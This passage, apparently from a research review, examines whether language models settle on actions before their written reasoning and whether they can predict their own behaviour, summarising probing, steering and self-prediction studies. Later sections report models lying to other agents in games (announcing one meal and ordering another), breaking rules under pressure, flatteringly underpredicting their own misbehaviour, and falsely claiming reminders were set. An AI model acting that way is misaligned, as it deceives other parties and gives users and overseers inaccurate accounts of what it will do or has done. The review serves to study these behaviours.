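Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. A pupil who can't multiply 17 by 23 in her head hasn't settled on 391 before she writes out the working, and a model that needs intermediate steps is in the same position. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found this difference between tasks within the same five models. Before the models began reasoning, probes could usually predict their answers to questions about sport, history and social behaviour, with most scores above 0.9. On logic problems, where reasoning generally helped the models most, the probes scored only 0.69 to 0.88. One of the models, Gemma 2 9B, got 65 per cent of the logic problems right without reasoning and 90 per cent with it.

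In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a similar split in two much larger models. When a question mainly required recall, their probes could detect the final answer almost from the start, long before the written reasoning showed it. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became detectable more gradually, at about the same rate as the written reasoning revealed it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often go from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Okcu and colleagues found a more gradual change, so models may not all commit in the same way.

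Results differ between models even on the same task. On the recall questions, Boppana and colleagues found that answers were easier to read early in larger models than in smaller ones. Mendi and Bent trained a version of Qwen3-8B to say at once whether it would speak up. Before this version wrote anything, a probe could read its decision with a score of 0.997, while the text-only classifier scored 0.621. So training can affect whether a model decides before it writes its reasoning. All of the probing studies used models whose inner workings are open to outside researchers, and most of these models were small.

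The studies also differ in what they compare their probes with. The main analysis in Esakkiraja and colleagues includes no classifier that sees only the text. Anyone who reads "play baby Shark" beside a tool that sets the volume can guess that the model probably won't call that tool. A probe might therefore score well by detecting that the tool doesn't fit the request, which is a reason for the model's choice, without detecting the choice itself. The evidence from Datta and colleagues that tool choices are stable doesn't rule this out, because the right tool may have been obvious from the request.

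### A readable future isn't always a plan

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) starts from the rats whose brain activity represented paths down both arms of a maze, and asks whether a language model has anything similar. He distinguishes having information about a possible future, working that future out, and using it to choose. Finding the information with a probe doesn't show that the model works the future out or uses it to choose.

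In Sion's experiments, Google's Gemma-4-31B read the rules of a small maze and answered "A" or "B" to choose a first move. Sion tested whether the model's activations just before the answer showed where the rejected route would have led. The main test used 293 pairs of mazes that differed in the rejected route. For each pair, a probe had to identify the place two steps along that route in both mazes. It succeeded on 2.0 per cent of pairs, slightly below the 2.8 per cent expected from guessing. A simple classifier using features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5 per cent.

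Sion then built a better probe, which succeeded on 69 per cent of pairs in exploratory tests. It could have done so even if the model had not considered both routes. Each maze had only two places two steps from the start, one on each route, so a probe that could identify the place on the chosen route could find the other by elimination. A classifier that did this succeeded on 82 per cent of pairs.

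He therefore redesigned the mazes so that elimination no longer helped. The rejected route now split in two, with one branch leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the branches swapped roles between paired mazes. The probe picked the right branch 52.1 per cent of the time, which is not clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing (p = 0.18). It identified how the *chosen* route continued with 75.6 per cent accuracy, so it wasn't simply too weak to read anything. When the rules came in a different order, its accuracy on the rejected route was higher, at 70.3 per cent. Sion doesn't conclude that the model had no information about the rejected route, because another probe might find some.

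Even the information about the chosen route may play no part in the choice, and Sion didn't test whether changing it would change the answer. Okcu and colleagues did try to control a choice, using activations from the last few tokens of reasoning. A probe could estimate quite well from these how strongly the model preferred one move over the others. Steering the activations towards a particular move produced that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than steering in a random direction. When they replaced all of the activations at one layer for those tokens with activations from another decision, the model switched to the other decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases. Arghal and colleagues changed their model's moves only when they altered every layer at once. The models may still have used the information the probes read, since a network may store the same information in many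 places, but these experiments don't show that they did.

### Has the model decided?

The man on the bus met four conditions, none of which requires words: his state settled which option he would take, guided the act, shaped his other preparations and would have made him correct a mistake.

There is some evidence that a model can meet the first. Tool choices rarely change during the reasoning, and preferences on the grid stabilise halfway through. But the models' choices were easy to reopen, whereas the man on the bus doesn't reconsider at each stop. An added sentence often changed the move on the grid. In another experiment, Cox and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that contained a mistake. On questions about historical anachronisms, this changed more than half of the correct answers in every model, although the models hardly needed reasoning for those questions. A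 better test, like the one suggested for the rat, would offer the model a slightly better tool either at the start or after its preference has stabilised, and check whether it is less ready to switch when the offer comes late.

Steering shows that some internal patterns help to cause an action, but guiding an action takes more than causing it. In Davidson's example, a climber's thought of letting go loosens his grip, so the thought causes the movement without guiding it. A state that guides a tool call should help the model get round obstacles. Researchers could test this by making the first call fail because a date is in the wrong format, and seeing whether the model corrects the date and calls the tool again. They would then have to weaken the pattern that the probe detects and check whether the model gives up sooner. There is already good evidence that written reasoning guides actions,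 since changing the text often changes the action. But this doesn't show that a state not expressed in words was guiding the action before the reasoning began.

*What's the plan?* (2026) describes a test for the third condition. If the answer to a question is "an eye", researchers can steer the model towards "heart" before it writes any of the answer. If it then writes "a heart", the coming noun has affected the word before it. Steering worked quite well at changing answers to neutral questions across 23 models. Choosing "a" or "an" to suit the next word is preparation, but only one word ahead. To test an action, researchers could give the model a weather tool that needs a postcode and see whether it looks up the postcode first. Steering it away from the weather tool should then also stop it from looking up the postcode.

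None of these studies tests the fourth condition, but random draws offer a natural way to test it, because they occasionally pick a very unlikely token. Suppose two tools would work equally well and a model's activations indicate that it will call the first, but the draw produces the name of the second, or the researchers insert it. If the model goes back to the first tool, the reason can't be that the second was worse, so the model may be correcting a mistake in what it did. As with the rat on the moving floor, the researchers would also need to check that the model's activations indicated the first tool throughout.

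## Can language models say in advance what they will do?

Researchers can also ask a model what it is going to do, instead of reading its activations. A correct answer doesn't show that the model has special knowledge of itself, because anyone who has used a chatbot can predict that it will refuse to help build a bomb. Researchers have therefore compared models' predictions about themselves with other models' predictions about them.

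### Self-prediction or family resemblance?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, claimed that models do have knowledge of what they will do. They asked models hypothetical questions, such as what the second character of their answer would be if asked to continue a list of animals. The models had to answer without written reasoning. The researchers then made the real request in a separate conversation and compared the answer with the prediction. At first, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on unfamiliar sets of requests rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

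Binder and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. They concluded that Llama had access to facts about itself that the examples didn't contain. Self-prediction worked only for simple tasks, and models struggled to predict features of longer outputs such as stories.

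Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer a simpler explanation. A woman's identical twin may predict what she will order for dinner better than a stranger who has studied her past meals, even though the twin can't see into her mind. Similarly, Llama may predict its own behavior better than GPT-4o can just because GPT-4o is less like Llama.

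They tested this on 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that started their training. They asked each model questions such as which of two sentences was better English, and compared its answers with the probabilities it gave the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than the similarity between models would predict. The study shows that predicting a model's behavior better than a very different model does isn't enough to establish self-access. It doesn't show that similarity explains Llama's advantage, because its models had no training in self-prediction and grammar is a different subject from Binder's. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) adds that the comparison model should see the same prompt and output as the model reporting on itself.

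### Strangers to themselves

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the most thorough comparison so far of models' predictions with their behaviour. It covers nine tests of behaviour, including lying under pressure and cheating on tasks, and 12 models from six developers. Three leading models are counted twice, with and without reasoning. In one test, a user objected to the model's correct answers in various academic subjects, and the researchers measured how often it gave in on each subject. They then asked the model to predict those rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in.

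They scored predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, so a model did well if it could tell in which situations it was more likely to misbehave. The table gives the average scores:

| What the predictor had to go on | The model's predictions about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |
| The model's record in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 (an outside model with the same record) |
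| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |

Predictions improved with more information, but models had no advantage in predicting themselves. An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted a model's behaviour from its record better than the model itself did. When a model saw the exact questions, asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do worked about as well as asking what it would do itself. Because the measured rates were noisy, even a perfect predictor would have scored less than 1, but 0.24 was typically less than a third of the best possible score. Predicting a model's behaviour from the average of the other models' measured behaviour scored 0.53.

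The average of other models' answers about *themselves* also predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 versus 0.24). That comparison is a little unfair, because an average of several answers usually contains less noise than a single one. A better comparison tests one model's answers against its own behaviour and against the behaviour of other models. The scores were 0.27 and 0.25, an advantage of only 0.02.

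This might not matter if all models behaved alike, because a model would then have nothing distinctive about itself to know. Models do mostly find the same academic subjects hard. But in tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, nearly all the variation that the researchers could measure reliably was particular to the model. The models saw only the start of those long tasks, so their predictions may have failed partly because long tasks are hard to forecast. Across all nine tests, a model's predictions from the exact questions added a little information beyond what other models' behaviour provided. Blandfort and Pawar point out that this could come from reading the questions well, without any self-knowledge.

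Asking models about themselves did change their predictions of harmful behaviour. Given only a description of the situation, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Students made similarly flattering predictions about whether they would buy a daffodil for charity.

The results suggest that these models predict their own behavior by applying a theory of how AI assistants behave. This is like Ruth answering "Will you be on the six o'clock train?" by thinking about what commuters generally do. The leading models' predictions about themselves weren't significantly better than the smaller models', although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

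Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to make some narrow predictions about themselves, but the training changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. A model needs a description of itself that is still true after it has learned it, just as a companion who tells a hiker which way he will go needs a prediction that is still true after the hiker has heard it.

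### Predicting the next words and the end of the reasoning

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict single answers, not how often they would do something. In one task, a model had to say, without reasoning first, which word would appear at a given position in the first ten words of its response. Llama 3.3 70B did best, with 60.4 per cent correct, and the weakest model scored 38.2 per cent.

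In another task, models predicted what they would choose after reasoning. Each model reasoned through each of several two-option ethical dilemmas ten times, and the researchers recorded how often it chose each option. They also had it predict its eventual choice without reasoning and, separately, make a choice without reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were, so it was doing more than reporting its first reaction.

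This may still not be self-knowledge. Naphade and colleagues found that asking another model, Qwen3-32B, for a prediction made it draw on more of the dilemma's text. They conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis, like the one written reasoning would provide. If so, the model predicts its considered answer by thinking about the dilemma more carefully, much as Daniel answers "Will I go?" by thinking about the wedding.

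Across these two tasks and two others, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, which seems to contradict *Strangers to Themselves*. But the two studies asked models to predict different things. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a feature of a single answer is present in the computation that produces it, while the rate at which a model gives in across many conversations is not present in any single computation. A model might therefore have access to its next few words without having access to how often it behaves a certain way.

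*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also reports an advantage for self-knowledge. Models' explanations of their own behaviour helped others predict it better than explanations by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger. But neither study compared models with near-copies of themselves, so the advantage could still come from similarity, like that of the identical twin.

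### "Did you mean to say that?"

Some systems let users write the start of a model's reply. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could tell such words from their own. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident.

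The models usually said it was an accident. This shows little by itself, because anyone reading the conversation could see that "bread" was an odd reply. So Lindsey repeated the test while adding the pattern of activations for "bread" as the model read the sentence, before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 then apologised less often. It sometimes claimed it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

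Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words. Apologies fell more when the added pattern matched the word than when it belonged to an unrelated word, and adding the matching pattern after the reply had no similar effect. So the model's answer depended partly on its state before the word appeared. Another model reading the conversation couldn't have told the two versions apart, because the text up to the answer was identical.

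Lindsey graphs the size of the effect but doesn't give a single success rate. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and it depended on adding the pattern slightly over halfway through the network's layers. In a separate experiment, Lindsey told models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the thought about 20 per cent of the time, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable.

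A model that disowns "bread" is a little like Anscombe's man who presses Button B when he means to press Button A. It treats the word as a mistake in what it did, and its answer depends on something like what it had been about to say. But it gives that answer only after the word has appeared, so the experiment doesn't show that it knew beforehand what it would say. Having a word come to mind also isn't the same as deciding to say it. In the altered runs, the model claimed a word it hadn't chosen, so it can be wrong about what it meant.

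### Why these are mostly tests of forecasting

In most of these experiments, apart from Lindsey's, researchers ask a model what it *would* do in some situation. The model answers in one conversation and acts in another, with no memory of the first. Even if it made a decision when asked, it would have no way to carry it out.

Suppose Ruth decides to catch the train, then forgets that she did and has to decide again. Her first decision is a good guide to where she will be at six only if she is likely to make the same decision again. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own behavior in a similar way, by privately working out its answer to the request and then reading off the second character. This resembles transparency, because the model answers a question about itself by considering the request, but the answer it works out privately does not guide what it later does.

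Scores on these tests are therefore not evidence for or against the decision account, and neither are models' reports about their habits. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained add-ons that get models to describe behaviour implanted by earlier training, such as switching to French after a trigger word, but the models never decided to behave that way.

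### How to test for knowledge by deciding

A better test would let a model decide, ask it what it is going to do, and then let it act on that decision. For example:

1. An agent has to book one of two equally good hotels. It reasons about them until it has settled on one, but hasn't yet written which.
2. The researchers ask which hotel it will book.
3. It does something else for a while, such as looking for flights.
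4. It books a hotel.

A second model, the forecaster, reads the same text and predicts the booking. If the agent knows what it will do by deciding, the accuracy of the two should look something like this, with invented figures:

| | Before the agent settles | After it settles, before it answers | After it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent** | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| **Forecaster** | 50% | 50% | 95% |

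At first, neither the agent nor the forecaster can do better than guess. At the end, the forecaster knows what the agent will do because the agent has said so, just as Ruth's neighbour knows about the train because Ruth has told her. The middle column matters most, because the agent has decided but not yet announced its decision, and only that decision could give it an advantage over the forecaster. Such moments probably exist, since Okcu and colleagues found that a model's preferred move usually stabilised before the model announced a move in its reasoning.

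The question might prompt the agent to pick a hotel on the spot, as the tone might have prompted some of the typists to choose a word. The agent might also book that hotel later only because it can read its own answer. To rule out both possibilities, researchers could copy the agent's state just before the question and let the copy book a hotel without being asked. If the agent's answers match the copy's bookings, the choice didn't depend on the question. The test would need hotels that the agent picks equally often when it starts afresh. Otherwise, the answers and bookings might match only because the agent always picks the first hotel on the list.

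Choosing the forecaster is also difficult, because a near-copy of the agent that reads the same reasoning may settle on the same hotel and "predict" the booking by making the choice itself. Accuracy alone then couldn't distinguish deciding from predicting, so the researchers should also vary the evidence. After the agent has settled on the first hotel, they could tell both models that the agent booked the second in 18 of 20 earlier runs. The forecaster should become more confident that the agent will book the second hotel, but the agent shouldn't change its answer, because its past choices between the hotels don't make its present decision less likely to lead to a booking. However, a record of failing to make bookings it had decided on should make the agent less confident too.

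### Agents that announce one action and take another

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, heard theirs, and then acted. In one game, each agent orders a cheap or an expensive meal and the group splits the bill equally. GPT-5.2 departed from its announcement 96.7 per cent of the time, usually by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one.

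It may still have known what it would order. In more than 90 per cent of those cases, its private plan already contained the order it went on to make, so it ordered what it had privately planned at least 87 per cent of the time (0.967 × 0.9). Someone who texts her neighbour that she is coming home, while intending to stay for the drinks, is lying, but she may know perfectly well where she will be. To find out what an agent knows about its future actions, we should therefore look at its plan, not at what it tells others.

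Plans were less reliable guides to action in another game, where one agent has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. GPT-5.2's plan and announcement agreed but its action differed from both in 27.9 per cent of all cases. There may have been a good reason for the change, since the model had just received information about whether any other agent was offering to make the sacrifice.

Shi and colleagues also showed each agent its plan again before it acted, so an agent could follow the plan as Moria follows her notes, without having kept any intention in between. They did not have an outside forecaster predict the actions. A companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that nine models departed from announced actions in 56.6 per cent of cases. But the researchers had assigned those announcements, so the models weren't breaking decisions of their own.

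Other studies compare what agents say they will do with what they do over a longer task. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans for browsing the web, fixing software or doing household tasks in a simulation, and then carry them out. Depending on the model and task, between 12 and 68 per cent of runs completed the planned steps in order. The models followed longer plans less often. On one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 84.5 per cent of its shortest plans but only 24.7 per cent of those with more than ten steps.

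Length alone would account for some of that decline. An agent that carries out each step as planned 90 per cent of the time will complete a three-step plan 73 per cent of the time and a ten-step plan 35 per cent of the time. A sensible agent also changes its plan when a web page is not what it expected, as the shopper does when he sees good tomatoes. These results therefore do not measure how often models fail to do what they have decided, but they do make it doubtful that a model writing a long plan knows every step it will take.

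Agents do better when they only have to keep to a general commitment. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents always said they were strongly committed to complying with their rules, and they broke them under pressure in only 2.9 to 6.2 per cent of runs. That is about as reliable as Ruth. But someone who predicted compliance every time would have been right just as often, and nobody could have told from the agents' statements in which runs they would break the rules.

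An agent may also promise something it cannot do. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning" to models that run only when a user writes to them. When the models had no tools and weren't told about this limit, 45.9 per cent of responses from four small open models either promised a later action the model couldn't perform or claimed it was already set up. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figure was 4.4 per cent. These models were wrong about what they could do, like the shopper whose list includes something no shop sells. Telling the small models about the limit reduced their failures to 25 per cent. Giving them a scheduling tool also helped, but they sometimes promised a reminder without using the tool to set it.
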